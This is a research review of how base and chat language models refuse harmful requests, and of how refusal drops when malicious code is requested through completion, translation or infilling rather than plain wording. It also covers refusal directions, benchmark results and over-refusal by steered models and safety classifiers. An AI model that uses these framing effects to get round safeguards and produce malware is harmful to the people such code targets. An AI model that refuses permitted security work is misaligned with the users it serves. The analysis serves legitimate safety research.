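The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and they read responses as a check. They warned that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot, so the exact rates don't mean much. Even so, a 48% refusal rate is far too high to fit the claim that base models don't refuse. But this rate is weak evidence of how often base models refuse malware requests, because few JailbreakBench prompts concern malware.

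Some chat models refuse less often than these base models did. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of harmful prompts. The tests used different prompts, but the label "base" or "Instruct" clearly isn't enough to predict how often a model refuses.

### Were they really base models?

Several readers of the 2024 results doubted that these were base models in the usual sense. The Qwen team reported that for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, it mixed instruction data into pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. It may well have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. Both models came out after ChatGPT, so their training data could have included its refusals. One commenter suspected that the developers had added some safety tuning without saying so, which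 is hard to rule out when they don't publish their data.

The models did refuse, and these objections concern where the refusals came from. The models could have learned to refuse from chatbot dialogue in their pretraining data, without a separate safety stage. The researchers acknowledged as a limitation that they didn't know what Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained on.

LLaMA 1 is harder to explain this way. Its web text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and its other sources were unlikely to contain chatbot refusals, yet it refused about half of the instructions. Its refusals were short and blunt and often expressed inability or confusion, whereas Vicuna gave long moral explanations. The researchers called the refusals that expressed inability "incompetent refusals". One suggested explanation is that people often write online that they are sorry, can't help and don't know how.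 A model could learn to reproduce such replies without learning that harm is a reason to refuse.

Refusals of this kind can make a weak model look safe. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), one model "refused" all of the harmful Hausa prompts before the researchers' own tuning. A judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. It seems to have been bad at Hausa rather than cautious. A test of base models therefore needs harmless prompts too.

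*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the Llama 3.1 8B base model refused 21% of harmful requests but only 1% of harmless ones. A model that apologized only because it couldn't answer would probably have refused more of the harmless requests. This is fairly good evidence that some base models refuse selectively, although Llama 3.1 came out after ChatGPT, so its training data may include ChatGPT's refusals.

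One of the researchers behind the 2024 experiment later tested Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a known public dataset, after a suggestion in the discussion. In a plain user-and-assistant format, it refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. With Vicuna's opening description added, it refused 100%, though many of the refusals were again incompetent. The description calls the assistant's answers "helpful, detailed, and polite" and doesn't mention harm or refusal. If adding two sentences can raise refusals from 13% to 100%, a base model's refusal rate depends at least as much on the prompt as on the model.

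Pretraining can also be designed to make a base model safer before any fine-tuning. The *Safety Pretraining* project, which added refusal dialogues to its pretraining data, also created JB-Completions, a test of whether base models complete unsafe prompts. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a base model trained in the ordinary way had an attack success rate of 9.89% on this test, while two versions also trained on reflections about safety had rates of 2.92% and 1.01%. These rates measure unsafe completions rather than refusals.

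### The refusal direction

The models' internal activations offer another way to ask whether refusal begins in pretraining. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful and harmless prompts tend to land in different places, the line from one group's average to the other's gives a direction:

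r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Arditi and colleagues calculated this difference from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in each of 13 chat models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They calculated it at every layer for each template token after the instruction, then kept the difference with the strongest effect on refusal as the refusal direction. Adding this direction to a model's activations on harmless requests made the model refuse those too, so the direction helps cause refusals as well as tracking them. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

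They then looked for the same direction in four base models. They measured how closely each activation a lined up with the chat model's refusal direction r, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, r) = (a · r) / (‖a‖ ‖r‖)

A similarity of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety tuning repurposes it for refusal.

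This comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a base model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Telling them apart would help it predict text, since a page about making weapons continues differently from a recipe. The comparison doesn't show that the model uses this distinction to refuse.

The September 2024 experiment came closer to showing that. When the researchers added a refusal direction to the base models' activations, the models refused more than 88% of harmful requests and also began to refuse harmless ones. Directions taken from the chat and base versions had similar effects. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, further tests suggested that both versions rely on the same direction to refuse, so chat training probably strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

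The direction carried over less well in LLaMA 1. Adding it still produced refusals, but the base model's own direction often produced claims of inability, and the base model's refusals didn't seem to depend on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study of chat models, may help explain this. It found that refusals for reasons other than safety partly depend on additional directions, so "I don't know how" may have a different internal basis from "I won't". LLaMA 1 is also weaker than the two chat-era families, so the absence of ChatGPT text isn't the only possible cause.

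### What chat training changes

Du and colleagues found a sharper difference between base and chat models. They compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with two models trained from it, Meta's Instruct version and a supervised fine-tuned version from the Tülu 3 project. Both trained models refused harmful requests almost every time, at rates of 98% and 99%. Their refusal directions had little similarity to the base model's, but the direction that tracks whether a statement is true was very similar in all three models.

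They also added refusal directions to the models' activations on harmless requests and measured how often the models refused:

| Model | Refusals with its own direction added | Refusals with the base model's direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59% | 59% |
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 85% |
| Meta Instruct | 100% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that a base model's refusal direction generally doesn't transfer to the chat model. This is right for Meta's Instruct version but seems too strong for the Tülu model, where the base model's direction produced refusals 85% of the time. The two chat models come from different developers, so the difference could be due to their training data as much as their training stages.

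Du and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, in which the earlier group had found good transfer. The two results are compatible because the earlier group changed activations in base models, whereas Du and colleagues used base directions to change activations in chat models. If chat training adds new ways to trigger refusal, a chat model's direction can work in the base model even if the base model's direction doesn't work in the chat model.

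Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, examined the change in more detail using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation into a few active "features" from a large dictionary. A feature may correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Python programming. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features each on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The base model's features described the chat model's activations almost as well as features learned from the chat model itself.

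However, the two versions often used different features for the same text. Galichin and colleagues found that, on tokens where the base and chat activations differed substantially, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either version were active in both. They call this "feature drift", because chat training mostly keeps the same set of features but changes which ones the model uses.

A refusal experiment on Gemma 2 2B compared the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful prompts in the chat model with the 64 that did so in the base model. Only five features appeared in both sets. Adding a combination of the chat set's features to the chat model made it refuse harmless requests about half the time, while adding a combination of the base set's features did so less than 5% of the time.

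Galichin and colleagues present this as evidence that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones. Fine-tuning does seem to reuse existing concepts, but the result doesn't rule out new ones. The best combination of 64 features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The rest might consist of other existing features, or chat training might have created some of it. They also assume that base models don't refuse, which the behavioral tests contradict.

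Qwen2.5 was an exception in the autoencoder tests because its base and chat versions differed little. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. If that is right, at least this family of models now learns during pretraining some of what developers used to teach in chat training.

### Why a source file is different

All of the base-model refusal rates above come from requests, and the 2024 tests explicitly presented them as messages to an assistant. A base model that has read many such conversations may predict that the assistant will refuse. It has no comparable reason to predict a refusal inside a Python file. A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter:

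P(refusal) = P(dialogue) × P(refusal in a dialogue) + P(file) × P(refusal in a file)

Here P(dialogue) and P(file) describe how strongly the prompt resembles each kind of document. Suppose a model refuses 48% of harmful requests in dialogues and none in source files. If a prompt looks 95% like a dialogue, the model refuses 45.6% of the time. If it looks 1% like a dialogue, the rate falls to 0.48%, even though the model and the harmful purpose are the same.

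The first words of a reply also affect whether a base model refuses. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first few tokens of replies from the base model Olmo 3 7B and let it write the rest. When a reply began with an apology, the model tended to refuse harmful requests and harmless ones, including one about stopping a Python process. Two other openings differed only in punctuation and spacing, yet the model gave harmful responses to 0.2% of unsafe prompts with one and 42.4% with the other.

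Different openings also moved the model's activations towards different kinds of training text. An apology moved them towards text containing refusals, while another opening moved them towards code and science. Wang and colleagues showed that training data can cause such associations in mathematics. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of the training data, where "okay" often introduced worked reasoning. Starting a reply with "chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on a mathematics test, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. They didn't run a similar experiment on refusals, so the evidence for refusals is only correlational.

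In code completion, the programmer has usually written the start of the code, so the most likely continuation is more code. A base model that refuses in a dialogue would therefore probably refuse much less often when completing a file, though none of these studies tested this.

### Evidence from base code models

MalwareBench comes closest to a direct test. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced it, lists CodeGen-Multi, StarCoder and StarCoder2 without the "Ins" label it gives many chat models, so these are almost certainly base models. The researchers sent the models requests for malicious programs and scored each response 0 for a refusal, 1 for an irrelevant response, 2 for a basic idea without code, 3 for a flawed program and 4 for a complete program.

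The table shows some of the results for the plain requests. The last column is the average score divided by the share of responses that weren't refusals, which gives the average quality of those responses.

| Model | Refusals | Average score | Average score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi 350M (base) | 65.63% | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| Code Llama 7B Instruct | 54.38% | 1.63 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 53.75% | 1.84 | 4.0 |
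| Code Llama 70B Instruct | 89.69% | 0.39 | 3.8 |

CodeGen-Multi scores as safer than two of the chat models when only refusals are counted. When a chat model didn't refuse, it usually wrote a fairly complete program, whereas CodeGen-Multi mostly produced something irrelevant or a vague idea. In a published example, it was asked for a script that redirects web traffic and wrote unrelated Python code for reading a file. Li and colleagues call this kind of failure in small models "passive defense".

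Many of CodeGen's apparent refusals are probably failures of the same kind. The model came out in 2022, before ChatGPT, and has only 350 million parameters, so it is unlikely to have learned to refuse two-thirds of malicious requests. The judges also disagreed about what counted as a refusal. On reworded versions of the requests, they put StarCoder2 3B's refusal rate at 41%, 77% and 32%. For OpenAI's o1-preview, a chat model, their figures were all between 76% and 80%, although they disagreed about some other chat models.

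These results don't show how often base code models refuse, and Li and colleagues didn't compare the base models with their chat versions. Newer base code models may behave differently. Qwen3-Coder-Next's base version is more likely than CodeGen to produce real refusals in a dialogue, because its pretraining included instruction data. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of whether a base code model refuses malicious requests in a dialogue but completes the same programs in a source file.

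## Does refusal learned in chat carry over to code completion?

Nobody seems to have run that comparison on a base code model, but *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar one on eleven chat models. In those models, refusal carried over to code only in part. They refused 40.36% of requests that described a malicious program in words, but only 15.36% of requests to complete a malicious program and 7.29% of requests to translate one into another programming language.

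### The same malware as words and as code

Chen and colleagues searched GitHub for malware and kept 392 repositories that had at least 200 stars. GPT-3.5 summarized what the code did, and two of the researchers checked and edited the summaries. From these they wrote 182 requests for malicious programs. Eighty contain a telltale term such as "flood attack". The other 102 only describe what the program does, such as sending enough traffic to use up a network's bandwidth. Another 100 prompts combine these descriptions with known jailbreak templates.

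Only 91 of the malicious programs were complete enough to use as code. The researchers turned each one into a translation prompt, asking for JavaScript if the original was in Python and for Python otherwise. They also wrote 80 completion prompts, each containing a malicious file with a piece missing. A placeholder marks the gap, and a comment describes what the missing code should do. Another 20 completion prompts give only the opening line of a function and a short description.

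All eleven models were instruction-tuned, and the researchers sent every prompt in the model's own chat format. GPT-4 labeled each response as a refusal, as harmful or as unclear. The table shows refusal rates for six of the models.

| Model | Described in words | Completion | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 68.79% | 28.00% | 9.89% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 65.96% | 14.00% | 9.89% |
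| Llama-3-8B | 56.38% | 35.00% | 13.19% |
| GPT-4 | 53.90% | 13.00% | 4.40% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 48.58% | 7.00% | 1.10% |
| Mpt-7B | 44.33% | 38.00% | 28.57% |
| Average of all eleven | 40.36% | 15.36% | 7.29% |

A model's refusal rate for natural-language requests is a poor predictor of its refusal rate for code completion. Llama-2-13B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B had refusal rates within three percentage points of each other on natural-language descriptions, but Llama-2-13B refused twice as many completions. Mpt-7B's refusal rate fell much less than the others' between descriptions and completions. It may have been better at recognizing malware or more reluctant to work on code in general. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no harmless files for comparison.

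Chen and colleagues compare Llama-2-13B with CodeLlama-13B and suggest that fine-tuning on code may weaken refusal. This is doubtful because Code Llama wasn't built from Llama 2 Chat, so code training couldn't have weakened the refusals Llama 2 Chat had learned. The two models also had different safety tuning, which could explain the difference in refusal equally well.

The GPT-4 judge was accurate enough for differences of this size. Two researchers labeled a sample of 269 responses by hand. GPT-4 caught all 60 real refusals and wrongly counted five other responses as refusals, so the published refusal rates may be slightly too high. Chen and colleagues report a weighted accuracy of 96.2%, while the counts in their table give an unweighted agreement of 88.1%. Most of the disagreements were over whether a response was harmful or unclear, which doesn't affect the refusal rate.

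### What goes into the average

Chen and colleagues also give an overall refusal rate of 28.71%. This combines 282 prompts in words with 191 prompts containing code, for which the average refusal rate was 11.52%:

(282 × 40.36% + 191 × 11.52%) / 473 ≈ 28.71%

With equal numbers of prompts with and without code, the same models' overall refusal rate would have been 25.94%. If nine prompts in ten had contained code, which may be closer to how programmers use an assistant in an editor, it would have been 14.40%. An overall refusal rate for a code model therefore means little unless we know the mix of tasks.

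The 40.36% is an average of very different results. The models refused 60.80% of the descriptions that used a telltale term, 28.43% of those that didn't, and 36.18% of the jailbreak prompts. Removing the telltale term therefore lowered refusals by about 32 points, while moving from descriptions without the term to code completion lowered them by only about 13 more.

Some models didn't show that further drop. Llama-3-8B refused 28.43% of the plain descriptions and 35.00% of the completions, and Mpt-7B refused 36.27% and 38.00%. For these two models, the wording of the request seems to have mattered more than whether it came with code. Llama-2-13B, by contrast, refused 69.61% of the plain descriptions, slightly more than its average for requests in words, but only 28.00% of the completions.

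### How much a completion helps an attacker

The missing pieces averaged 3.8 lines and were never longer than 17. Chen and colleagues counted any completion as harmful, even if the new lines were harmless by themselves, because the finished program would be malicious. This is a reasonable test of whether a model refuses to take part but a poor measure of how much it helps, since someone who already has the rest of a ransomware program may gain little from four more lines. The researchers also didn't check whether the finished programs ran.

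Each model answered each prompt once, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. CodeLlama-13B's 7.00% on completion therefore means seven refusals, and a difference of a few points between two models could easily be chance. The average drop in refusal rate from words to code is much larger.

The models date from 2022 to 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current models refuse. More importantly for code completion, the researchers asked for the missing code in a chat message, where a refusal is an ordinary reply. RMCBench may therefore overstate how often the same models would refuse in an editor that uses infilling markers.

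### Why models refuse code less often

One explanation is that safety tuning data is mostly English. Chen and colleagues note that the widely used preference datasets contain almost no malicious code, so a model is rarely trained to refuse it. The large effect of telltale terms fits this explanation, since a model trained on English requests could learn to react to words such as "attack" without learning to recognize an attack written in code.

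The researchers suggest that training on prompts like theirs might help, but they didn't try it. Code Llama's safety data included prompts about risks specific to code, yet CodeLlama-13B refused only 7.00% of completions. Those prompts were probably mostly requests in English. If so, adding more English requests about malware may not be enough, and the training examples may need to contain malicious code.

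Another explanation is that a program's purpose is harder to see in code. For example, a phishing page can be an ordinary login form that sends the password to the wrong place. Phishing had the lowest refusal rate of the benchmark's eleven categories of malicious code, at 13.99%. Refusal also seemed to depend on the programming language. The models refused 15.82% of Python prompts, 4.33% of Go prompts and no Bash prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that models understand Python better because they have trained on more of it. This is plausible, but the kinds of malware probably differ between languages too.

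They also suggest that a model attends less to safety while it is working to understand code, and they liken this to some published techniques for getting past refusal. If so, longer code should lead to fewer refusals, and they say their results confirm this. But their table doesn't support that conclusion, because it gives the share of all refusals that came from prompts of each length, not the refusal rate at each length. Prompts under 500 tokens accounted for 65.68% of the refused completions. If about two-thirds of all the completion prompts were that short, the refusal rate would be about the same for shorter and longer prompts.

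For translation, the paper gives enough information to check part of the claim that longer code leads to fewer refusals. Prompts of 1,500 to 2,000 tokens made up 12% of the translation prompts but 22.22% of the refusals, and those of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens made up 5% of the prompts but 9.72% of the refusals. The models therefore refused these long prompts nearly twice as often as the average translation prompt. The numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues may be right to attribute such anomalies to chance, but these results hardly confirm the claim.

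A third possibility is that a model treats the request as help with existing work, since the malware is already there and the user only wants it finished or converted. The translation results give this idea some support. A translation prompt contains the entire malicious program, so the program's purpose should be easier to recognize than when part of the code is missing, but the models refused translation about half as often as completion.

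The 20 short completion prompts could account for much of that difference, however. A function's opening line plus a description of what it should do is close to a request in words. Suppose the models refused these 20 prompts at the 40.36% rate they showed for descriptions. To reach the overall 15.36%, they would have refused the other 80 at this rate:

(15.36% − 0.20 × 40.36%) / 0.80 ≈ 9.1%

That is not far above the 7.29% for translation. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the two kinds of completion prompt, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how weak the evidence about framing is. A direct test would ask the same model to write, finish, translate and fix a bug in the same malicious file, with the writing task starting from a description. Chen and colleagues didn't do this, and the other two explanations would need their own experiments.

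### Offensive words in program edits

Research on offensive wording comes closer to a controlled test because researchers can put a single harmful word wherever they like. In their 2025 study of program edits, Tan and colleagues found that models detected harmful text significantly better in comments than in the names of functions and other program elements. Comments are usually written in ordinary English, so this fits the idea that safety tuning works best on text that resembles the examples used in tuning.

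Tan and colleagues (2026) took ordinary Python exercises and added an instruction to rename a function's first parameter to an extremely offensive word. Using five such words, they made 820 prompts from the HumanEval benchmark and 2,135 from another set of exercises. They then compared several ways of prompting the models to notice the problem.

The paper's own method has the model state, before it writes any code, whether the instructions contain anything harmful and how it will deal with that, and then what the function must do. The full version of the prompt also includes a worked example. The table shows how often two of the six models, given the prompts based on HumanEval, produced code that passed the tests and left out the offensive word.

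| Prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 20.61% | 0.37% |
| Task plus "Let's think step by step" | 20.49% | 0.49% |
| Task plus a short safety reminder | 43.05% | 1.95% |
| Safety check before coding, no example | 70.49% | 23.41% |
| Safety check before coding, with example | 89.51% | 25.24% |

GPT-5.4-mini already reasons before it answers, but when given only the task, it usually used the offensive word. Telling it to think step by step didn't change how often it did this, but telling it to check for harm first made a large difference. The safety check didn't make its code worse: it passed the tests 95.98% of the time with the check and 94.63% with the task alone.

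The last row probably overstates the benefit, because the worked example shows a model noticing and replacing an offensive parameter name, which is almost exactly the behavior being tested. The version without the example is a fairer measure, although its instructions also mention offensive parameter names. Even so, the rise from 20.61% to 70.49% suggests that GPT-5.4-mini could already recognize the problem but usually didn't act on it while coding.

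Checking first also helped in the 2025 study. When Tan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder 7B check each request for harmful content before responding, it refused, with a warning, almost six times as many harmful requests.

A similar check might make models refuse more malicious completions, but malware is a harder case. An offensive parameter name is visible in the instruction, whereas a malicious program's purpose may only become clear from many lines of code that each look harmless. The right response also differs, because a model can replace a slur and still finish the exercise, but ransomware usually has no harmless version.

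### What developers report for current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a test of malicious requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The test uses 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware or for software that monitors someone without their consent, and 61 prompts for permitted security work, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times.

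| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

These refusal rates are far higher than those in RMCBench, and the models rarely refused legitimate requests. But the two sets of prompts differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much refusal has improved. The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 is about two responses out of 610, which is too small to be meaningful. Opus 5 was the most willing to help with both malicious and legitimate requests. Sonnet 5 was the least willing to help with legitimate ones. This is consistent with what Anthropic reported when it released Sonnet 5, that the model refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

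On 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, however, Opus 5 refused more often than Mythos 5.1 (93.75% compared with 85.71%). This is another sign that a model's refusal rate in one setting doesn't reliably predict its rate in another. Anthropic's coding results don't separate requests to write malicious code from requests to finish or translate it, so they don't show whether the drop that Chen and colleagues found shrank or persisted in these models.

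Classifiers separate from the model can in principle stop a malicious completion that the model would have written. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1, the version for general use, adds classifiers that block risky exchanges about cybersecurity. Anthropic ran the Claude Code test without them. When someone downloads a model and runs it privately, the only protection is the model's own refusals, so its weakness on code matters more.

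Classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks, such as patching a known vulnerability, than Fable 5 did, but still more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The company says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at hacking. It kept the same division between Fable and Mythos for the next versions in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.2 and says organizations doing beneficial security work can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

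How restrictive such safeguards look depends on which requests are counted. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that the same model refused nearly 100% of the company's questions on biology and cybersecurity. Both figures can be right, since most sessions involve neither subject. A security professional would have run into the safeguards far more often than the 5% suggests.

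OpenAI says it took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, training the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably and adding monitoring and other protections. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests in one cybersecurity evaluation, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That evaluation seems to have used jailbreaks, so the result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 90.3%.

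The public version of Astra will review code for security problems and patch them, but it refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a vulnerability is real. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI is limiting more advanced uses to a small group of testers before expanding access for defensive work. Whether Astra fulfills a request for security code may also depend on who is asking. OpenAI says in the model's system card that it trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests, those useful to both attackers and defenders, from users flagged as potentially high risk.

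Google seems to have published no comparable refusal rate for malicious coding requests as of early December 2026.

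## Can autocomplete run on a safety-tuned chat model?

RMCBench tested code completion through chat messages, but autocomplete usually uses infilling markers with a base model or a model specialized for completion. A chat model can also do autocomplete, and Zhang and colleagues found that one way of using it cut attack success on a safety benchmark from nearly 100% to 20% or less. But they changed the model and the format together, so their test can't show how much of the improvement came from safety tuning.

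### Why editors rarely use chat models

One reason is that a chat model expects its chat template, which conflicts with the markers of an infilling prompt. This conflict applies to a hosted service that accepts only chat messages, but a downloaded chat model can run without its template, as another group's experiments below show. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the conflict makes it infeasible to use a chat model with infilling markers.

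Chat models are also worse at infilling. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, they tend to insert code in the wrong place, repeat the code before the cursor and overwrite the code after it. GitHub therefore trains special models for completion in its coding assistant, Copilot.

Speed matters too, because a suggestion is useless once the programmer has typed past it. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is why commercial tools favor small models, such as JetBrains' 4-billion-parameter Mellum. Some editors add a second model that edits code on request, but this makes the system slower and more complicated.

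Some models can do both chat and completion. Google Cloud's *Codestral 2* describes one from the French company Mistral that handles both instructions and infilling. Mistral's safety options may still depend on the type of request. LiteLLM's *Codestral API [Mistral AI]* shows an optional `safe_prompt` setting for chat requests to Codestral models, but Mistral AI's *Fim*, the reference page for infilling, doesn't include it among the request fields.

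### The instruction-tuning tax

*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much infilling skill chat models lose, which it calls the "instruction-tuning tax". It compared the base and Instruct versions of four Qwen2.5-Coder models and three DeepSeek-Coder models. In the infilling tests, both versions received the same infilling markers. In the completion tests, the models had to write the body of a function or method from a description. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder models got right.

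| Test | What is missing | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Infilling | One line of a function | 72.99 | 70.28 |
| SAFIM | A block, a condition or a library call | 69.70 | 57.38 |
| ClassEval infilling | One line of a class | 84.16 | 80.09 |
| BigCodeBench completion | The body of a described function | 54.60 | 59.90 |
| ClassEval completion | The body of a described method | 54.79 | 59.59 |

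The Instruct model did worse than its base version on all three infilling tests and better on both completion tests. All seven Instruct models beat their base versions on completion, probably because the descriptions resemble the instructions in their training data. Some Instruct models did improve on infilling. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, rose from 43.37% to 61.94% on HumanEval Infilling after instruction tuning.

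Much of the damage seems to come from models writing too much. Chang and colleagues read 50 failed answers per model on each test. On HumanEval Infilling, extra or redundant code accounted for 10% of the failures of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter base model and 48% of those of its Instruct version. Extra code may also explain why the Instruct version of the largest DeepSeek-Coder model scored only 11.02% on SAFIM. That model could still infill, since it scored 70.57% on HumanEval Infilling, slightly above its base version.

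Some of the paper's numbers need caution. It reports that the smallest DeepSeek-Coder model fell from 61.96% in the base version to 24.10% in the Instruct version on HumanEval Infilling. This contradicts its problem-by-problem counts, in which the Instruct version solved 103 problems that the base version missed and missed only 48 that the base version solved, a net gain of 55. The same check supports the SAFIM result for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The base version alone solved 2,823 problems and the Instruct version alone solved 643, a difference of 2,180 out of 17,720, or 12.3 percentage points.

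The loss is much larger when researchers ask for the missing code in words. Zhang and colleagues tried three wordings with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen Instruct model, and the best scored 38.5% on SAFIM, compared with 70.0% for the base model with infilling markers. With markers, the same Instruct model scored 57.38% in Chang and colleagues' tests. The two groups averaged SAFIM's parts differently, but that probably can't explain a gap of almost 19 points. So chat models keep much of their infilling skill, but they use less of it when given an ordinary chat request.

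The loss in infilling performance also depends on how developers tune the model. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen's 7-billion-parameter base model on public instruction data and tested 12 checkpoints during training. Average infilling scores fell from 66.10% to 64.80% in the first stage and to 64.61% in the second. Qwen's own Instruct model averages about 61.05% on the same three tests. A developer who wants a chat model for autocomplete could probably avoid much of the loss, especially by keeping some infilling examples in the training data.

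### Completion as search and replace

Zhang and colleagues instead changed the format to suit the chat model. Their method, search-and-replace infilling, marks the cursor with a comment and sends the code as a chat request. The model first repeats the part of the code that it will change, including the comment, and then writes the replacement. The editor's software finds the repeated part in the file and swaps in the new version. For the half-written sorting function used as an example earlier, a simplified reply would be:

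```
SEARCH
    result = list(items)
    # code to complete
    return result
REPLACE
    result = list(items)
    result.sort()
    return result
```

Search-and-replace makes the model repeat the old code, so it has to locate the change before writing it. The software also doesn't need line numbers, which language models often get wrong. The model can edit the cursor's line and about ten lines around it, so it can fix a nearby mistake as well as fill the gap. In a test with errors planted near the gap, base models using infilling markers scored 0.0% on exact match, because infilling can't change the surrounding code. With search-and-replace, Qwen's Instruct model scored 14.0% and DeepSeek-V3's chat model scored 24.5%.

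On ordinary completion, the format helped most of the chat models tested. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter Instruct model rose from 38.5% to 54.4% on SAFIM, and DeepSeek-V3 from 60.0% to 73.7%. Both still scored below their base versions. The Qwen score is also below the 57.38% that Chang and colleagues got from the same model with plain infilling markers, a setup Zhang and colleagues did not test. Some of Google's models did much worse with the format. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 62.8% to 19.8%, and Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini models often misquoted the old code or left out the comment marking the gap.

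To improve the scores, the researchers trained a family of models called SRI-Coder on 20,000 search-and-replace examples and 60,000 general coding instructions. The 32-billion-parameter version beat the original base model on four of five completion benchmarks. The paper claims a win on all five, but its tables show the two effectively tied on SAFIM, with 69.9% for SRI-Coder and 70.0% for the base model.

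On SAFIM, the smaller versions of SRI-Coder scored below their base models. At 7 billion parameters, SRI-Coder scored 57.0% against 61.2% for the base model, and at 0.5 billion it scored 25.3% against 35.0%. This is a problem for autocomplete, where small models are attractive because they are fast. But on ExecRepoBench, which runs the completed code, the 7-billion-parameter SRI-Coder scored 51.5%, compared with 19.8% for the base model.

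The two methods took almost the same time at each model size. That is surprising, since search-and-replace has to write out existing code as well as new code. In the sorting example, it takes six lines of code to add one. Perhaps the base models often failed to stop before the 256-token limit. The times are also averages over whole benchmarks, so they don't show how long a programmer would wait for a single line.

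Commercial autocomplete is already moving towards suggesting edits. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a Copilot feature that can suggest changes anywhere in a file. GitHub uses a custom model for these next edit suggestions. They seem to run separately from ordinary completions, which kept working when next edit suggestions stopped during an outage described in GitHub's *Disruption with Copilot next edit suggestions* (2026). One editor can therefore contain several models, and a safety result for its chat window is weak evidence about its autocomplete.

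### Does completion inherit chat safety?

Zhang and colleagues argue that search-and-replace lets completion "inherit" the safety of a chat model. They tested this with SAL, a benchmark with two difficulty levels of attacks on code completion tools. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model and format | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder base, infilling | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder Instruct, search-and-replace | 13.8% | 20.0% |
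| DeepSeek-V3 base, infilling | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 Instruct, search-and-replace | 5.5% | 7.1% |

The paper also lists GitHub Copilot at 98.8% and 99.4%. Those figures come from a paper that Cheng and colleagues presented at a conference in early 2025, so they describe an older version of Copilot and are weak evidence about the current one.

The differences between base and Instruct are huge and appear in two model families. For someone choosing between these two setups, this is a good reason to prefer the chat model with search-and-replace. But the claim of inheritance is about the cause, and the experiment covers only two of the four combinations needed to test it. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the combinations are:

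| | Infilling markers | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100.0% / 97.5% | Not tested |
| Instruct model | Not tested | 13.8% / 20.0% |

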